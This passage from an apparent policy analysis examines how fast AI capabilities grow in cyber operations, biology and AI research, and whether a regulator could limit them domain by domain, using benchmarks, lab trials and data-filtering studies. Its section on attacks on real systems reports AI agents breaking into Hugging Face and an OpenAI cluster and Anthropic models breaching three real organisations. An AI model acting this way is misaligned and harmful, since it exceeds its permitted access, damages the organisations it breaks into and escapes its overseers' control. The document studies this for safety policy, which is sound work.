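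Lyptus Research, another group, found a similar rate when it tested models on offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

In these figures, cyber horizons were doubling slightly more slowly than software horizons before Mythos Preview, which doesn't support the assumption that cyber ability grows faster than everything else. AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills, so the similar rates aren't surprising. The case for treating cyber operations as the fastest domain depends mostly on what happened in 2026.

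Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to measure that jump. The version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch found much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and companies had just begun spending far more on the search. So progress can be uneven within cybersecurity too, and a limit based on this index would mostly restrain exploit writing.

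### Biology and chemistry

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and compares them with experts who have PhDs or equivalent experience. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge, and the experts scored 38%. In 2022 the models did about 40% worse than the experts. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and in 2025 the best did about 60% better. Chemistry is behind but catching up.

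Progress was also uneven within biology. Models first beat experts at advising on failed experiments in mid-2024, and the best now score almost 90% higher. Models didn't beat experts on questions that included a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, until mid-2025. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, because they failed at steps such as joining the sequences in the right order. Laboratory trials provide a separate kind of evidence by measuring what people can do with a model's help.

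| Field and source | Period | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock mathematics contest (METR) | to mid-2025 | about 3 months | 4 |
| Software, 80% horizon (AISI, from METR's data) | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.9 |
| Cyber, November 2025 estimate (AISI) | from 2023 | 8 months | 1.5 |
| Cyber, February 2026 estimate (AISI) | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 2.6 |
| Cyber (The Decoder, on Lyptus) | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 |
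| Self-driving (METR) | to mid-2025 | about 20 months | 0.6 |
| Biology and chemistry (AISI) | 2022 to 2025 | none | none |

### Why rates in different units cannot be ranked

AISI's relative scores imply that models answered about 23% of the biology questions correctly in 2022 and about 61% in 2025. One could fill in the last row by converting this rise into doublings, but there are at least three ways to do that.

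| What one counts | 2022 | 2025 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 23% | 61% | 1.4 |
| Errors (halvings) | 77% | 39% | 1.0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.30 | 1.55 | 2.4 |

Estimates of AI progress in biology over three years range from a third of a doubling to 0.8 doublings a year, depending on a choice unrelated to biology. These figures measure doublings in odds, so they can't be compared with time horizons, which are measured in hours. A regulator should not conclude from AISI's figure of 2.6 for cyber operations that cyber progressed three times as fast as biology.

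*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no common scale provides a good general unit of capability. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Ratings like those in chess have a real unit, the chance of winning, but it has no meaning outside a contest. On scales built like IQ, the size of a step depends on the statistician's modelling assumptions.

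Time horizons are a better measure because an hour of expert work is a real quantity. But few people would call a doubling from one minute to two in office work as important as a doubling from eight hours to sixteen in cyber operations.

The common-pace rule uses the ratio *g*/*a*, a domain's growth divided by the growth its institutions can absorb. The units cancel, so the regulator can measure cyber operations in hours and biology in odds, as long as both halves of each ratio use the same unit. But for biology, someone then has to estimate how many times the odds of answering a question correctly can double in a year before health agencies can't keep up, and I don't know how anyone would begin.

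### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues avoid the problem of units by comparing models with people. For each task they take the model's result *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*. They then clip the result so that it can't go above a ceiling *C* or below −*C*, with *C* = 3 as their example:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, limited to the range from −*C* to *C*

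The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these scores across *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

*J* = √( ((*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²) / *N* )

A model that is equally far above the human average on every task gets a *J* of 0, as does one that is equally far below it. With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in mathematics and visual reasoning are 3.01 apart, so its *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, so its *J* is 0.91.

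Two tasks are weak evidence about a model that people use for thousands, and a different pair of tests could have made Gemini look more jagged over the same period. The tests also limit what the index can measure. A perfect result is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the mathematics contest and 1.57 on the visual puzzles. A model with perfect results on both would therefore still have a jaggedness of 0.47.

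For pacing, the ceiling *C* is a bigger concern. In an invented example, a model's hacking skill rises from 3 standard deviations above the average expert to 6, while its office skills rise from 0 to 1. With *C* = 3, the hacking score stays at 3, so the gap between the scores shrinks from 3 to 2 and the index falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Without clipping, the index would have risen to 2.5. The index would therefore show the model becoming smoother just as its most dangerous ability moved further ahead. Morris and colleagues call the ceiling somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, but a skill that no human has would exceed either ceiling.

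They also doubt that a model with more even abilities is always safer. Planning a biological attack requires reasoning, technical knowledge and practical skills together, so a model with no weak areas may be more dangerous than one with a single spike in ability. They recommend tracking both the general floor of ability and the fastest-growing spikes, which requires more than one number.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

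The jaggedness index measures how far apart abilities are at a given time. Most of the evidence on whether they advance together comes from work on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model.

Ho and colleagues describe the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It borrows from the statistics of school exams, where pupils don't all sit the same papers. The statistician estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, all at once, so that the formula

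expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

matches the published results as closely as possible. With an invented slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with an ability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73% and one at 160 would score 88%.

This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are, and that gap helps determine how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon.

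Anthropic reportedly uses the same method internally. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, and scales each one to the same level as its general index. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The indices can therefore show that one model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming. This means they don't give a regulator everything it would need to set separate limits for each domain.

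Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on a general index despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only for hacking could therefore stay well below a limit based on that index.

### What is left after general capability

A single score predicts a model's results on individual benchmarks quite well, which it would not do if abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in a set and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

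Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to all the main benchmarks, so it works like a measure of general capability.

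Only one other component was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and only barely. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but badly at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The analyst showed the pattern to a colleague, who recognised it as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest scores all belonged to Claude models, and the lowest belonged to GPT-5.

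Later data fit this. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, in most generations, Claude models have been better at software engineering than their general scores suggest. They have been worse at mathematics, though the gap is less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Five points correspond to a doubling, so that gap is less than a fifth of a doubling, and differences between developers look small next to the progress they all share.

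Researchers don't agree on how many factors underlie language models' test scores. Ilic (2023) found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number depends on which models and tests a study includes.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that could produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance, so a developer who improves it gets better results in every field. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but every developer works on all of them at the same time because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a general factor alone doesn't show why abilities improve together.

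Separate limits for each domain can't work in the deep world, because cyber ability can't slow down unless everything else does. In the contingent world, a developer could stop working on cyber skills while continuing work on biology and office tasks. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they wouldn't need if general progress were enough.

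### Correlated levels and correlated growth

These correlations are calculated across models, and newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates therefore pushes the correlations up. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on nearly any test, which shows that the tested abilities have all grown but not whether they grew at the same time or for the same reason.

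An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose five generations of a model have the following abilities, measured in doublings since the oldest generation.

| Generation | Cyber level | Cyber gain | Biology level | Biology gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

Ability levels in cyber and biology rise together across generations, with a rank correlation of 1. But in generations when cyber ability improves quickly, biology ability improves slowly, and the correlation between the gains is −1. A developer who alternated between the two fields would produce this pattern, and could slow down in one without slowing down in the other.

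Growth in two domains can be perfectly correlated and still differ in speed. If AI's cyber ability always advanced three times as fast as its biology ability, both could depend on a single general ability, but one target rate would suit only one of them.

Few studies look at growth directly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes time in its analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. It points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not merely how many abilities someone has.

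Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether domains advance together. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on a general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics. On all three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

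If one general ability drove progress in every domain, all four measures should have shown a faster rate. Epoch suggests that the three faster measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes performance on them easy to improve with reinforcement learning, which developers have deliberately done. The evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

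The experts interviewed for AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* similarly attributed uneven progress to how hard results are to check, which would explain why AI falls behind on some office work. It can take years to find out whether a business strategy was sound, and even then nobody may know which decision mattered, so a developer has no clear signal to train on. Much of cyber security is easier to check because an exploit either runs or doesn't.

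### Where developers think the cyber skill came from

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its broader skill with software, and Pachocki treats cyber ability as a by-product of better text prediction. In both accounts, cyber ability comes from general improvement, so it would be hard to limit without slowing everything else.

These accounts are plausible, but outsiders can't check them, because only the developer knows which tasks it used in reinforcement learning and how many involved security. The two explanations also overlap. A company that trains a model intensively on finding software bugs can truthfully call that programming training, although much of it will carry over to hacking. Comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with security tasks and one without, would settle the matter, but neither company bases its explanation on such a comparison.

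Some cyber progress clearly comes from work on cyber tasks alone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around an existing model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best setup also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The model hadn't changed, so a limit on general capability wouldn't have applied.

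### The three domains with shared progress

The three-domain example has so far treated each rate as a single number. To allow for shared progress, let *g* now stand for general progress only, with today's pace as 1. Growth in a domain is then

growth = (share of general progress) × *g* + domain-specific work

Suppose that general progress at today's pace adds 2 doublings a year to cyber ability, 0.75 to biology and 0.5 to office work, and that domain-specific work adds another 1 to cyber, 0.25 to biology and nothing to office work. As before, the totals are 3, 1 and 0.5, and institutions in each domain can absorb one doubling a year.

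| Policy | Cyber operations | Biology | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| End cyber-specific work | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| End cyber-specific work and halve general progress | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Slow everything to a third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Stop general progress, allow cyber-specific work | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ending all cyber-specific work does not slow the other domains, but cyber ability still doubles twice a year, which is twice the rate network defenders can absorb. To bring it down to one doubling a year, the regulator also has to halve general progress. Biology then falls to 0.625 doublings a year and office work to 0.25, but both still advance much faster than they would if every domain were slowed to a third of its speed.

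The bottom row shows what would happen if a limit on general capability were the only tool. Cyber-specific work alone uses up the whole allowance of one doubling, so general progress would have to stop completely. Progress in office work would also stop, because in this example it comes only from general progress.

The more cyber progress comes from general AI progress, the more other domains would lose if cyber were slowed to one doubling a year. If general progress contributed only 1 of cyber's 3 yearly doublings, ending cyber-specific work would be enough, and separate limits would work as their supporters hope. If it contributed all 3, there would be no cyber-specific work to end, and general progress would have to fall to a third of its current rate. Biology would then slow to half a doubling a year and office work to a sixth of a doubling.

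Epoch's components don't measure how much of cyber progress is general. One component accounts for about half of the variation in scores, but that figure describes differences between models rather than growth. Work that every developer does at the same time would also look general in such an analysis. If all the leading companies trained their models on security tasks in the same year, cyber scores would rise along with everything else, and a strong common factor would appear in the analysis even though a regulator could have limited the security training.

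Developers could recover some of the lost speed by working harder on the domains that no longer advance with general progress. In the example, office work would return to its old rate if work on office tasks alone added 0.25 doublings a year. Work on biology would have to add 0.375. Because biology is hazardous, a regulator would want to know whether the extra work was going into drug design or into skills that someone could use to make a weapon.

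## Whether fast gains on tests mean fast growth in danger

The doubling times for software and cyber operations come from tasks that evaluators set up and score, but a regulator who lets the most dangerous fast-moving domain set the pace needs to know how fast the danger in each domain is growing. Test scores can double without anyone becoming better able to cause harm, and danger can rise sharply in a year when scores barely move. The strength of the link between scores and danger differs greatly among cyber operations, biology and AI research.

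### A simulated attack on a company network

Most cyber tests check one skill at a time, but an intruder in a real network has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

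A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about 18% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

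When an attack takes many steps, a small improvement at each step can also greatly raise the overall success rate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and a single failure ends the attempt. To complete 3 attempts in 10, a model must succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. To complete 6 in 10, it needs 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which would barely show up on a test of single skills, therefore doubles the number of successful attacks.

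AISI made its test network easier to attack than many real ones. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, and faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it is inside, but that how it would do against well-defended ones is uncertain.

Defenders could greatly reduce the share of attacks a model completes without changing its score on a test that has no defenders. Suppose a model completes 60% of undefended attacks. If defenders had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and throwing it out, the model would complete about 12%. If they had a 20% chance at each step, it would complete about one in 2,000. Both detection rates are invented for illustration.

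Even a one in 2,000 chance of taking over a network is a concern, because software attacks are easy to repeat. Someone who tried 10,000 networks at those odds would take over about five of them.

### Attacks on real systems

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can get into systems that people are using. Fist and Khan recount that the agents worked together and also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic and AISI later reported similar but less complex incidents. Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

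Defenders were slow in the OpenAI case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI took four more days to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out.

These incidents prove that such attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence of how fast the danger is growing. There have been only a handful, and nobody has published a count of the attempts that failed. The agents also had the computing resources of leading AI companies, which few criminals could match. Still, cyber operations are the one hazardous domain where an AI system has not only passed tests but also caused the kind of damage the tests are about.

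### Biology on paper

Results on biology tests look just as alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model, from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

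AI also helps beginners with written and computer-based biology tasks. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

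Even on a written test, however, people fail to use much of the information a model can provide. Novices who took the virology test with AI scored only 28%, about half of what the models scored alone.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to real laboratory work. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, four hours a day for eight weeks. They were given objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

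The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Together, they model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did no better on the core sequence, which surprised most forecasters. It did somewhat better at growing cells, although chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.059). It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

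With nine completions among 153 people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. From this model they estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having no effect, or even making novices less likely to succeed.

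The trial is most useful for setting an upper limit on AI's effect. Models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have multiplied a novice's success at a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6, a much weaker effect than written tests suggested. The trial is much weaker evidence about real attackers, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and none of them were experts, who might get more out of AI. People with more practice using AI might also have done better, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model.

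No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, mentions laboratory trials at an early stage. Reflection also ran a paper-based trial comparing its model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gives novices material help. But the company reports that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, so the trial is a weak basis for ruling out help from either model.

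### Why the laboratory result may not last

One explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If this explanation is right, better models won't help novices much until somebody finds another way to teach those skills. A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests a less lasting obstacle. They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

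The DNA task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which needed no manual skill. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and 12 of them finished the task, a 21% success rate for the manual part. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate may have been as high as 41%.

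Sixty people in the AI group had ordered materials. If good advice had led all of them to start the lab work with the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, because the people who recognized bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect.

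In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should count on inexperience as a defence. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor.

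Other evidence suggests that models still lack the judgement of an experienced biologist. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge, which suggests that the weakness is one developers could train away. (The study is a small preprint from a company, and each agent tried each task once.)

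Machines may also replace some of the manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment, so the person making the request no longer needs the skill to carry it out. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and fixed some of the breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show a novice could do dangerous work there.

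### AI research

Faster AI research is dangerous mainly because it would bring forward dangers in other domains, so the danger depends on how much progress speeds up. Anthropic's automation index, from September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, not the resulting change in speed. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

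Both can be true, because the work that people still do limits the speed of the whole. Let *f* be the share of the work that AI does and *s* how many times as fast as people it does that work. If the tasks follow one another, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
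| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of research work it leads, research would be only 35% faster. The true effect is probably smaller, since people still supervise that work. The index is also rough, because Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

The formula leaves out computing power. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, automating everything else can at most double their speed. Fist and Khan add that research effort may bring diminishing returns, in which case researchers would need more help each year just to keep their current pace.

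The table also shows why a slow start isn't a reliable guide to later speed. Raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% barely changes the pace, but raising it from 90% to 99% can change it a great deal. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The last tasks AI takes over may be those that need research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying. The evidence on this is mixed, but on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Morris and colleagues argue that gains in coding will speed up research only if coding is what holds it back. The remaining bottleneck is therefore a better guide to future speed than the average share of work that AI does.

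### The weakest necessary step

The same mechanism is at work in all three domains. Causing serious harm takes several things at once, such as a workable plan, the materials, people or machines that can carry it out, and defenders who react too slowly. If every step is necessary and the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances:

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

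Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps that each work half the time, which leaves less than a 1% chance that all of them do. Olvera concludes that AI help with some steps improves the overall odds only slightly. That conclusion assumes only one try at each step. With five tries at each, the chance that all seven eventually work rises to 80%. The cost of materials, the risk of getting caught, and not knowing what went wrong keep real attackers from trying again. AI troubleshooting could remove the last obstacle.

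Weakness at one step of an attack can also hide growing danger for years. A hypothetical attack might need both expert knowledge, which AI tests measure, and manual skill, which they don't.

| Year | Chance that the knowledge is good enough | Chance that the manual work succeeds | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% | 19% |

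During the first three years, test results improve enormously, but the chance of a successful attack rises by only one and a half percentage points. A regulator might reasonably decide that the tests exaggerate the danger. In the fourth year, test results don't change, but cheap laboratory robots arrive and the danger grows tenfold. The robots have such a large effect because the knowledge is already there. In the first year, they would have raised the chance of success only to 4%.

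Forecasters also expect danger to grow more slowly than skill. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the Hong trial. Respondents associated a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success with roughly twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That seems sensible if obtaining materials and spreading a disease remain hard, but the same forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the trial.

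Institutions can also reduce danger by guarding a weak step in an attack. If companies that sell DNA refuse half of the dangerous orders they now fill, and attackers can't get the DNA elsewhere, the chance of a successful attack halves regardless of how much the attackers know. A pacing scheme could therefore reduce danger as much by guarding such a step as by greatly slowing the growth of AI ability.

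### A rising floor of general ability

Morris and colleagues argue that as a model's minimum level of general ability rises, it becomes more likely to grow dangerously strong in particular skills, because specialised skills are easier to develop on top of strong general ones. If so, a measure of general ability would give warning before any dangerous skill appears, earlier than tests for particular dangers would.

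Progress in software can raise the danger in biology without any new training in biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how coding agents can operate specialised biological AI models, which few people knew how to use before. This makes the models more accessible to novices and lets experts test far more designs. GovAI adds that future agents could help people remove the models' safeguards.

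General reliability matters most when a task has many steps. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing seven steps in a row rises from 48% to 70%, and its chance of completing 32 rises from 3% to 19%. In *Understanding AI Trajectories* (September 2025), Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues named insufficient reliability as one of the main weaknesses of AI systems, along with poor adaptability and a low capacity for original insight. Progress on any of these weaknesses would affect every hazardous domain at once.

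The argument is plausible, but Morris and colleagues don't test it, and they give reasons why uneven ability can make a system either safer or more dangerous. A system that excels in one field but can't carry out a long plan by itself still depends on people, who can stop it. But it might also pursue a narrow goal without the common sense to foresee the damage. Morris and colleagues call for research on how measures of unevenness relate to real risks.

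### Which domain should set the pace

If the worst ratio of growth to institutional capacity sets the pace, that ratio should use growth in danger rather than growth in test scores. The case that fast test gains mean fast growth in danger is strongest today for cyber operations, where agents have already broken into real systems, attackers can easily repeat their attempts, and attacks don't require handling physical materials. But test scores still overstate what a model could do against a well-defended network. AISI is building simulations with active defenders, which would give a regulator a better estimate.

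Relying on the laboratory trial alone could be a dangerous mistake, because it would give biology a low ratio and let cyber operations set the pace. In the fourth year of the invented example, the chance of a successful attack grows tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. If health agencies can absorb one doubling a year, biology's ratio jumps to 3.3, above the 3 for cyber operations in the three-domain example, with no advance sign in the test results. A regulator should therefore ask which domain could have the worst ratio by the time institutions have had a chance to prepare. For biology, that means tracking the price and ability of laboratory robots, the quality of AI advice to novices, and the screening of DNA orders, as well as test scores.

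New trials would help, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and four leading models came out while it was running. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, proposes running a new trial about every six months to check what the faster tests suggest. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, but a company can't do this once it has published the model's weights. Safeguards also take months to build, so companies would have to develop them before a trial showed that they were needed.

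A regulator could measure the pace of progress in AI research directly, but a limit on that pace would take effect only after research had sped up. A limit on the share of research work that AI leads could take effect earlier, but the gain in speed would still be small then, and companies could fairly say that little had happened yet.

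## Whether a general-purpose model can be held back in one domain

Separate limits for each domain work only if a developer can hold back one of a model's abilities while the others keep growing. The developer can try to keep the model from having the ability, which slows capability growth in that domain, or it can build the ability and restrict who may use it, which slows only the spread.

Suppose that in the three-domain example, where cyber ability doubles three times a year, access rules keep each new level of ability from attackers for nine months, while defenders can use it from the first day. That gives defenders a head start of 2.25 doublings. AI still advances two doublings a year faster than defenders do, so the attackers' tools overtake them after about thirteen and a half months. Like a single delay, the access rules give defenders extra time once but don't change the growth rate.

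### Leaving a domain out of the training text

Models pick up most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so the most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the texts about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could contribute to weapons. An AI model listed telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a program searched the whole training set for them. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and were kept. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. In the milder version, during the last phase of training, a small classifier trained on experts' examples chose which of them to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

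The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. On questions where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The original four-option test could overstate a model's knowledge, because someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%. The filtered models showed no loss on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment the same month on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also found that filtering worked well.

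Dangerous facts also appear in harmless documents, and models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2 learned some basic French from a few French phrases in the English web pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so medicine served as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

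The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, a setback of nearly 13 doublings. Removing whole documents had set it back by a factor of about 30, or about 5 doublings. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no measurable loss in subjects far from medicine, but they became slightly worse at biology. A filter against weapons knowledge would create a similar problem for vaccine research, which is closely related.

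### Whether filtering slows growth

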